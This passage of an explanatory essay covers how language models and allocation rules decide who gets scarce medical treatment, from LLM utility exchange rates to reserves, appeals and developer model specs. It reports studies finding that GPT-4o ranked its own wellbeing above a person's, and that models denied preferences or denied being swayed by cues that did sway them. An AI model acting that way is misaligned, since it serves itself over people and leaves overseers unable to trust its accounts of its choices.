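3. They find the set of scores, called utilities, that best predicts all the choices. The larger the gap between two scores, the more reliably the model should choose the higher one.
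4. For each country $X$, they fit a curve to the scores for different numbers of people, $N$:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X.$$

The exchange rate comes from finding numbers with equal utility. One life in country $X$ is worth $M$ lives in country $Y$ when $b_X = a_Y \ln M + b_Y$, so

$$M = \exp\!\left(\frac{b_X - b_Y}{a_Y}\right).$$

Mazeika and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o assigned the same utility to about ten American lives as to one Japanese life. The model also ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the US. In a separate comparison of wellbeing, measured in quality-adjusted life years, it ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The researchers note that the model may deny such preferences when asked directly.

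These rates do not mean that GPT-4o gives each American a tenth of the usual weight in a sum, because on a logarithmic curve the second life saved adds about 69 times as much as the hundredth, whereas a utilitarian sum would count them equally. The exponential also magnifies small differences between $b_X$ and $b_Y$. If the gap were half as large, the rate of ten would fall to about three, and if it were 30% larger, the rate would rise to about 20. A model that hardly responds to the number of lives saved has a small $a_Y$, so even a slight preference for one country produces an extreme exchange rate.

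This makes the figure of ten a poor guide to how strongly the model prefers one nationality, but it doesn't explain the preference away, because a model that treated countries alike would have an exchange rate of one whatever the shape of its curve. A more serious doubt is whether the model would choose the same way in any other setting, since it had no context here and no option to call the lives equal.

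### How one sentence can change the choice

*Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) tests how easily context changes such choices. Its questions resemble those used to estimate the exchange rates. A model must choose which of two groups of one to ten people to save from death. The groups differ in gender, age, wealth, nationality (American or Nigerian) or handedness. The models tested were GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 235B.

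The researchers asked each question without a cue, then with a cue favouring one group, and then with the same cue favouring the other. One cue was "It would make me really happy if you favored", followed by the name of the group. Others described a survey, gave a vague rumour, or offered three examples of earlier choices. On average, a cue changed the choice rate by 15 percentage points, while repeating the questions without a cue changed it by only 1.1 points.

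Of the cues' statistically significant effects, 17.7% were the opposite of what was intended. In one case, DeepSeek normally saved six old people over five young ones, but after a cue in favour of the old, it saved the young in six out of eight tries.

A model could also appear impartial but be easier to push towards one group than the other. This difference was significant in 44% of the cases where a model showed no clear preference without a cue. A test without cues would have rated the model neutral in all of these cases.

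Thinking mode weakened the effect of appeals to the user's feelings or preferences but strengthened the effect of examples of earlier choices. That could be a problem for a hospital that shows a model its past decisions to keep it consistent. If those decisions neglected a group of patients, the model could learn from them to do the same.

Models were often wrong about what had influenced them. Two models answered follow-up questions about the rescue choices and a test of social stereotypes. When a choice moved the wrong way, the model had usually noticed the cue, and in 78% of those cases it also denied that the cue had made any difference. This is a reason for caution about the explanations that Hosseini and colleagues collected. Nearly all the models that chose randomly despite rating a patient highly responsible acknowledged the responsibility and then appealed to fairness, but that doesn't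 prove that fairness caused the choice.

Models' recommendations in doctors' dilemmas seem less sensitive to wording. When Chandak and colleagues paraphrased the important sentences, three models changed their usual recommendation less than 9% of the time. Reversing an ethically important fact, such as which treatment the patient wanted, raised this to 23%. But paraphrasing does not push a model towards either option, so a plea from a relative could still have a larger effect.

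### Wealth and social background

Models can treat social groups differently even when they aren't ranking lives. In the stereotype test, Blandfort and colleagues asked models which of two people was more likely to fit a negative description. The models picked the person with less money 68% of the time. They were easier to steer away from this stereotype than towards it, so a suitable instruction might reduce the bias.

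The same assumption could make a model predict less benefit from treating a poor patient. The test did not involve medical advice, so it can't show how often this happens. Researchers could find out by giving a model the same medical record several times and changing only the patient's income or address.

### From vignettes to real patients

Vignettes can isolate the effect of one fact, which is hard to do with hospital records. Real heavy drinkers may also differ from other patients in age, income and other illnesses, but a vignette can change only the drinking. This makes vignettes good at revealing faults. If a model gives different weight to a patient's dependants because the question came in a different conversation, a hospital has good reason not to let it consider dependants.

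Passing such a test is weaker evidence that a model is safe to use. A hospital's system would use long records and local rules to rank dozens of patients, and a doctor might overrule it. Even outside medicine, a model's choices between two options don't fully predict what it will say in its own words. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with their highest estimated utility just over 60% of the time.

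A model that agrees with most people isn't necessarily right. Most people in the kidney survey would penalise a patient for past behaviour even when it made no difference to the transplant, and many ethicists would side with the models that refused to do so. Researchers can use vignettes to find such disagreements, but someone still has to decide which answer a hospital should follow.

The results also become outdated quickly, as the list of models shows.

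| Study | Models tested |
|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | 23 models; the exchange rates above are for GPT-4o |
| Dickerson and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B |
| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, GPT-OSS-20B, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 14B, Mistral Small 3.2, DeepSeek-V3 |
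| Blandfort and colleagues | GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 235B |
| Chandak and colleagues | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek Chat, Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large, Qwen 3 Max, Kimi K2, Grok 4, Sonar Pro, GLM 4.6, Ernie 4.5 VL |
| Hosseini and colleagues | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-OSS-120B, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 3.3 70B |

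In July 2026, Chandak and colleagues repeated their test on GPT-5.6 Sol, a successor to GPT-5.2. The newer model was even more consistent, giving nearly identical answers in 46 of the 50 cases, but its usual recommendation differed from GPT-5.2's in six. Its estimated weight on autonomy doubled to 12%, and its weight on justice fell from 14% to 6%. A hospital that approved GPT-5.2 and then accepted a routine upgrade would have changed its advice to some patients without having decided to do so.

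Before using a model, a hospital could run it on past cases to identify and count the patients who would have lost treatment. The hospital would need to give the model the same instructions and records it would have in practice, and repeat the test after every upgrade. The test would not show how patients would have fared under the model's choices.

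## Constraints on withholding treatment

A hospital that tests a model on past cases may find that almost everyone in one group would have lost treatment. It could change the weights in the objective, or keep them and forbid that result. Forbidding it restricts $F$, the set of permitted allocations in the formula. People who disagree about weights can sometimes agree on a constraint, but every constraint that changes who gets treated lowers the value of the objective.

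### The price of a reserve

A reserve is a share of a resource set aside for a group whatever the objective recommends. Suppose the designers set aside 20 of the 100 units for group B:

$$\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{group B}} c_i\,x_i \ge 20.$$

This pays for two people in B and takes treatment from 20 people in A.

| | No reserve | 20 units reserved for B |
|---|---|---|
| People treated in A | 100 | 80 |
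| People treated in B | 0 | 2 |
| QALYs gained by A | 200 | 160 |
| QALYs gained by B | 0 | 20 |
| Total QALYs | 200 | 180 |

Obeying the constraint takes 20 QALYs off the total that the system is meant to maximize.

The loss in QALYs doesn't prove that the reserve is a mistake, because it is calculated with the objective's own weights, which someone who wants the reserve probably rejects. If each QALY in B mattered three times as much as one in A, the reserve would gain 60 weighted QALYs in B and lose 40 in A. The designers could write that weight into the objective instead, but the system would then spend all 100 units on B, whereas a reserve lets them split the money between A and B.

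Eight people in B still die, and the reserve doesn't determine which two live. A lottery among the ten would give each of them a 20% chance. Designers can also require that each person in a group have at least a probability $p$ of treatment. If the group includes everyone who could benefit, the budget limits how high $p$ can be. When treating them all would cost ten times the budget, the system can guarantee each of them at most a 10% chance, and doing so uses the whole budget.

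### How reserves work and fail

Several US states used reserves for COVID-19 vaccines. Massachusetts announced a 20% reserve for hard-hit communities, and in March 2021 California set aside 40% of its doses for its most disadvantaged neighbourhoods. The economists Parag Pathak, Tayfun Sönmez, Utku Ünver and M. Bumin Yenmez showed that the effect of a reserve depends on both its size and the order in which a hospital hands out reserved and open doses.

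Suppose a hospital has ten doses and reserves two of them for a group whose members are 1st, 5th, 12th and 15th on the priority list. If it hands out the reserved doses first, they go to the members in 1st and 5th place, and the other eight doses go to the highest-ranked people left. Two members get a dose, just as they would without a reserve. If the hospital hands out the open doses first, the members in 1st and 5th place get two of those, and the reserved doses go to the members in 12th and 15th place. Four members now get a dose, although the reserve is still 20% of the supply.

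Medicine reserved for a group can also fail to reach it. Early in 2021, the Los Angeles Times reported that people from wealthier areas were using vaccine access codes meant for Black and Latino communities. In the Pennsylvania lottery for a COVID-19 drug, most winners never received their dose. Letting hospitals release unused doses quickly may prevent waste, but it also gives them less reason to keep looking for the intended patients.

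When a hospital reserves doses for several groups, the reserves can add up to more than the supply. Suppose it has 100 doses and reserves 40 each for people over 75, disabled people and people from deprived neighbourhoods. If each patient counts towards only one reserve, the hospital needs 120 doses to fill all three. If a patient can count towards several, 40 people who belong to all three groups could fill every reserve, leaving no reserved dose for a disabled 30-year-old from a rich suburb. Designers have to decide in advance how to count patients who belong to more than one group, and which reserve to reduce if supply is too short to fill them all.

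### Bans on using a trait

One kind of constraint forbids a system to base its decisions on a trait such as race or disability. The simplest way to implement it is to delete the trait from the data, which can work when a formula uses the trait directly. For years, a common formula for estimating kidney function gave Black patients a healthier score than other patients with the same blood test result, which could delay their placement on the transplant list. In 2022 the US transplant network told hospitals to stop using race in the estimate, and later let affected Black patients recover the waiting time they had lost.

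Deleting a trait from patients' data does not remove its influence when other data stand in for it. Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022), in *“Just” accuracy?*, discuss neural networks that match donated livers with patients. Programmers can leave out patients' addresses, occupations, gender and ethnicity, but a combination of clinical variables may still capture these traits, and nobody can measure how much the traits affect the ranking. Leaving out those clinical variables too would make the match less accurate and could send livers to the wrong people.

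A cost-based algorithm that gave Black patients less extra help did not use race as an input. Researchers found the bias because they had records of each patient's race. A hospital that deletes such records to comply with a ban on using race can no longer check whether the ban works.

A 2024 US rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act goes further than deletion. It forbids health providers and insurers that receive federal money from discriminating through the tools they use to support decisions about care, including AI. Since May 2025, they have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. The duty to identify tools by their inputs is poorly suited to the cost-based algorithm, which had no such input, but the general ban would still cover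 it.

Another US rule from 2024, under Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, limits how organisations funded by the federal health department can measure benefit. They may not deny someone treatment, or give them a worse chance of it, by using a measure that discounts the value of extending life because of disability. A hospital covered by this rule could not give Nina the heart on the ground that Michele's added years have a lower health score. The rule does not forbid every use of QALYs, and a measure that counted each added year equally would avoid the problem. Since 2010, a separate law has barred Medicare from using QALYs, or similar measures that discount life because of disability, as a threshold for coverage.

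These rules protect disabled patients from one reason for refusal, but they don't increase the supply of donor hearts or the money available for treatment. A payer that can't use QALYs can still refuse to cover an expensive drug for anyone, and if most of the people who need the drug are disabled, disabled people bear most of the loss.

### Individual assessment

Some rules forbid insurers to refuse treatment solely because similar patients usually benefit little. Since January 2024, insurers that run Medicare Advantage plans, the private form of Medicare, have had to consider each patient's medical history and circumstances when deciding whether care is necessary. The Medicare agency explained in February 2024 that insurers may use an algorithm to help with these decisions, but not one that relies on a larger data set instead of the patient's own record. In April 2025, the agency issued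 a new rule without the more specific AI safeguards it had proposed for these plans.

California has had a similar law since January 2025. An AI tool that a health insurer uses to review requests must consider the patient's own clinical history and may not rely solely on data about a group.

The word "solely" matters because every prediction about one patient depends on what happened to others. If a model gives a woman a 30% chance of walking again, that number comes from data on people who resembled her. In practice, an insurer can comply, and protect her from a crude average, by feeding more of her record into the model and letting her doctor add what the record leaves out, such as the fact that her daughter can help her exercise every day.

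But individual assessment can also take treatment away. In the earlier example of 100 patients with the same diagnosis, 80 lose their treatment when individual predictions are accurate. A rule about how to predict benefit therefore can't replace a rule about how much benefit is enough to justify treatment.

### A floor against catastrophic loss

*A harm-threshold model for ethical organ allocation* (Lin, 2025) proposes a rule for allocating donated livers that maximises benefit within two limits. The first bars the system from acting on a difference between patients unless it is confident the difference is real. The second is meant to stop it from passing over someone in immediate danger for a small or doubtful gain.

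Let $\mu_i$ be patient $i$'s predicted benefit from the liver and $\sigma_i$ the uncertainty of the prediction. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the probability that patient $i$ would benefit more than patient $j$ is

$$P(U_i > U_j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i-\mu_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}}\right),$$

where $U_i$ is the true benefit and $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. The rule requires this probability to exceed 95%. A patient who passes the test against every rival gets the liver. If nobody does, the leading candidates count as tied, and the system goes on to the second limit.

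A patient is in catastrophic danger if their predicted chance of dying within 90 days without a transplant is at least 30%. For each candidate, the system counts how many other patients would remain in that danger if that candidate got the liver, and it chooses the candidate with the lowest count. If candidates tie, it picks the one with the largest $\mu_i - z\sigma_i$, where $z$ is about 1.64, so an uncertain prediction counts for less. Because the rule only minimizes the number of patients left in danger, the system can always follow it, even with one liver and three dying patients, when a flat ban on leaving anyone to die would be impossible to obey.

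Lin tested the rule on US records of adults listed for a liver between 2002 and 2025. Lin drew 2,000 pools of ten candidates and selected a recipient from each pool twice, once with the rule and once with MELD, the standard urgency score. Over the first five years after transplant, recipients selected with the rule lived about three months longer on average than those selected with MELD. Raising the danger threshold increased the survival gain, but fewer urgent patients got a liver.

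Lin concludes that the safeguards don't reduce efficiency. That is true compared with MELD, which isn't designed to maximise survival after transplant. But looser settings of Lin's rule produced larger gains, so this constraint also reduces efficiency. The simulation also measured benefit as predicted survival with a transplant, rather than how much a transplant improves survival. Its main result covers only the people who received a liver, so it can't show whether more of the others died waiting.

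The order of the two steps creates a more serious problem. Suppose Yusuf has a 40% chance of dying within 90 days and would live 4.2 of the next five years with the liver. Xenia is in no immediate danger and would live 4.5 of those years with it. The table shows what happens as the predictions get more precise.

| Uncertainty of each prediction | Probability that Xenia benefits more | Who gets the liver |
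|---|---|---|
| 0.3 years | 76% | Yusuf |
| 0.1 years | 98% | Xenia |

Yusuf's danger and Xenia's advantage are the same in both rows. Yusuf loses the liver because the model has become better at confirming a gain of less than four months. Lin says a gain should be both meaningful and well supported before it justifies passing over a patient like Yusuf, but the formula tests only whether it is well supported. Designers could fix this by applying the danger test first, as Lin did in a simplified version for ranking the whole cohort, or by requiring a minimum gain, such as two years.

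Even a repaired floor would protect only people above its threshold. A patient with a 29% chance of dying within 90 days would get no protection, and neither would someone who faced years of severe pain without dying. Lin answers that officials can publish, debate and change thresholds more easily than a long formula of point weights. That is an advantage, because Yusuf's family could see which number had kept him from getting the liver.

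### Accuracy against explanation

A patient who is refused treatment may want to know why. But some of the most accurate models are black boxes, and even their developers can't say how the models reached a particular result. The philosopher Alex John London argues that medicine should value accuracy more than explanation. As Rueda and colleagues describe his argument, doctors prescribed aspirin long before they knew how it worked and still can't fully explain lithium. On this view, evidence that a treatment or a prediction works is what matters, and demanding explanations could harm patients by making models less accurate.

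Rueda and colleagues accept much of this for medicine in general but reject it for scarce treatments. If a hospital gives one patient a liver and another will die without it, the second patient is entitled to ask how the hospital decided. Fairness then depends on the procedure as well as the outcome. Without an explanation, nobody can check whether the model used an irrelevant trait, and it is hard to hold anyone responsible. They add that companies that don't have to answer for their algorithms have an incentive to make them more complex and harder to inspect.

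The aspirin comparison seems weaker when treatment is withheld. Someone who takes aspirin without knowing how it works hopes to benefit from it, while a patient who is refused treatment bears a loss for someone else's benefit. But that other person also has a claim to treatment. If 70 out of 100 liver transplants succeeded with a transparent model and 73 with a black box, choosing the transparent model would leave three more people without a working liver so that others could have an explanation.

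Public opinion gives London's position some support. Rueda and colleagues cite a study in which people valued both but tended to choose accuracy over explanation when a model allocated scarce treatments. In citizens' juries, most members also chose accuracy for kidney transplants, though they preferred explanation in criminal justice. Rueda and colleagues don't think a vote can settle the question, and they point out that some newer models are both accurate and explainable.

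In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than simpler models. In the data, patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. A system that used the prediction to assign intensive care beds might have denied them the care that was keeping them alive. An inspectable model makes it easier to see that such a pattern needs testing. A defender of accuracy can reply that the prediction was correct for patients who received the usual care, and that testing the system on its actual job would have exposed the mistake, but someone has to think of that test.

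Developers can also attach a second, simpler model that imitates the black box and explains its results. HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* reports Boris Babic and colleagues' objection that the simpler model only approximates the black box, which still makes the decision. A patient could therefore receive a clear reason that wasn't the real one. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that approximations can still improve users' understanding, make doctors who work with AI more accurate and help them justify their decisions. These benefits are a good reason to give doctors such explanations, but a weaker reason to rely on the explanations in a letter refusing treatment.

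Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, defend models that people can understand directly against the charge that preferring such models is a "lethal prejudice". Blackman reviews the arguments on both sides and finds a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against every medical AI that lacks an explanation.

Much of the dispute becomes easier to settle if hospitals explain the objective and the prediction separately. A hospital may be unable to explain why a neural network gave someone a 62% chance of surviving, but it can always say that it ranks patients by predicted survival, over how many years, and with what weights. Patients who lost out under the UK's liver score needed to know about its five-year limit, which they couldn't have learned from a list of inputs. Rueda and colleagues similarly recommend that when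 a black box is unavoidable, the institution explain why it adopted the system, what precautions it took against bias, and which ethical criteria guide the allocation. Hospitals should owe every refused patient at least that explanation. Accuracy testing can't replace it, because a system can predict accurately and still have a bad objective.

The need for explanation also depends on the shortage. Rueda and colleagues worry less about a black box that decides who gets a bed first if everyone will eventually get one. It depends on time too, since a doctor with two dying patients can't study a report on each. *Ethical, legal, and social issues of AI use in emergency healthcare* (Lim, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 papers and found that few had examined urgency or high stakes in any depth. It suggests that urgency might justify more flexible standards in some emergencies, while high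 stakes might call for stricter ones. In triage, a hospital could publish its rule beforehand and give individual reasons afterwards.

### Appeals

To respect a patient's right to appeal a refusal, a system must record its reasons, tell the patient and let a reviewer reverse the decision. US law gives most privately insured patients an internal appeal and then, for disputes about medical judgement, a review by an independent body whose decision binds the insurer. Since January 2026, Medicare Advantage insurers have also had to give a specific reason when they refuse advance approval for care other than drugs. They normally have seven days to decide, or 72 hours in urgent cases.

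Appeals help most when the mistake is specific to one patient, such as a missing test result. They don't help the many patients who never appeal. They also come too late for a patient who was denied an organ, because a surgeon can't take back a liver that another patient has already received.

An appeal can't help group B if the reviewer checks only whether the system followed its rules. A better procedure would let patients challenge the rules themselves and let reviewers refer repeated complaints to the people who set the system's objective.

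### A human decision before refusal

One constraint lets software approve treatment or advise on it, but not refuse it. A doctor must decide on each refusal the system proposes before it takes effect. In California, only a doctor or another qualified health professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary. A 2025 Texas law bars companies that review requests for insurers from using an automated system to make a refusal "wholly or partly". In Arizona, since July 2026, a medical director has had to review each such refusal individually and may not rely solely on someone else's recommendation.

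A doctor can sign a refusal without considering the case. Cigna's doctors signed 300,000 refusals in batches, which took them about 100 hours in total. At ten minutes each, they would have taken 50,000 hours. A law that requires human review but not enough time for it may change very little. Regulators could ask how long reviewers spend on each case and how often they disagree with the software. If they almost never disagree, the software may be excellent, or the reviewers may not really be checking it.

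European data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions made solely by a computer that seriously affect them. In December 2023 the EU's highest court held that a credit agency's automated score can itself count as such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a hospital could not avoid the rule just by having someone approve whatever treatment decision an automated score indicates.

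The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to judge eligibility for healthcare services, those that assess risk and set prices for health insurance, and those that triage emergency patients. Their makers must design them so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them. People seriously affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it. A private insurer's program for refusing claims does not clearly fit any of these categories. The duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses like these.

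Human review also works badly when the resource is fixed. A doctor who overrules the software to give a patient the last bed takes it from someone else, whereas approving one more procedure may cost an insurer money. If the software presents only the patients it proposes to refuse, the doctor won't see who would lose the bed instead, so reviewers of scarce treatments should be shown both patients.

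### People whom nobody refuses

Limits on refusals help only people who can request treatment. Group C is outside the scheme, so its 50 members never make a request, no doctor reviews their cases, and they have nothing to appeal. The scheme could obey every rule on human review while C received nothing. Patients also get no refusal they could appeal if a transplant centre never puts them on the waiting list, or if a care management algorithm never suggests them to a doctor.

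State insurance laws generally don't apply to health plans in which the employer pays for workers' care directly, and these plans cover most Americans who have insurance through work. Two patients in California could therefore have the same illness and the same insurance company but different protection against a refusal by AI.

Designers can extend reserves and minimum chances to outsiders, because these rules guarantee treatment instead of regulating refusals. But they must first identify the outsiders and accept that the scheme's members will pay.

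### What AI developers tell their models

Companies that make general-purpose models also set constraints on how they behave, and these could affect patients whenever a hospital or insurer uses one of the models. In these cases, the patient is usually neither the customer who set up the model nor the person typing to it.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) describes a revision of the company's public account of how its models should behave. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and acting with care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. Those people include a patient whom an insurer might refuse. But the spec's foundation is faithfulness to human intent, and the model works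 within the limits that OpenAI, developers and users set.

OpenAI doesn't want its models to allocate resources according to their own idea of the common good. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which predates the Spec's revision, describes benefiting humanity as OpenAI's own aim, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". It argues that otherwise OpenAI would be deciding moral questions for everyone. The revised Spec keeps a similar limit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes its warning against a model that privately decides "what future society should choose". He also notes that users can now explicitly override the guidance on controlling side effects, which worries him.

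Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) gives Claude models more explicit guidance about third parties. It distinguishes Claude's principals (Anthropic, the businesses that build on Claude, and users) from everyone else. Claude should still use good judgement about other people's interests and wellbeing. In a negotiation, for example, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests. It should generally follow a business's instructions if there is plausibly a legitimate reason for them, but give the business less benefit of the doubt the more harmful the instructions could be.

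Under this guidance, an insurer could ask Claude to check requests against the insurer's coverage rules, and Claude should not mislead patients about the result. Claude would have more reason to object if the insurer told it to refuse valid requests from people who seemed unlikely to appeal. Although Claude should be honest with patients and considerate of them, it would not be their advocate, so they would still need a doctor or someone else to argue for treatment.

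Hospital triage is harder because all the patients competing for a bed may be third parties. Telling a model to care about each of them rules out cruelty and carelessness, but it doesn't determine whether the bed should go to the patient closest to death or the one who would live longest. The hospital has to supply a rule for that choice; otherwise, the model's answer will depend on priorities that nobody at the hospital chose.
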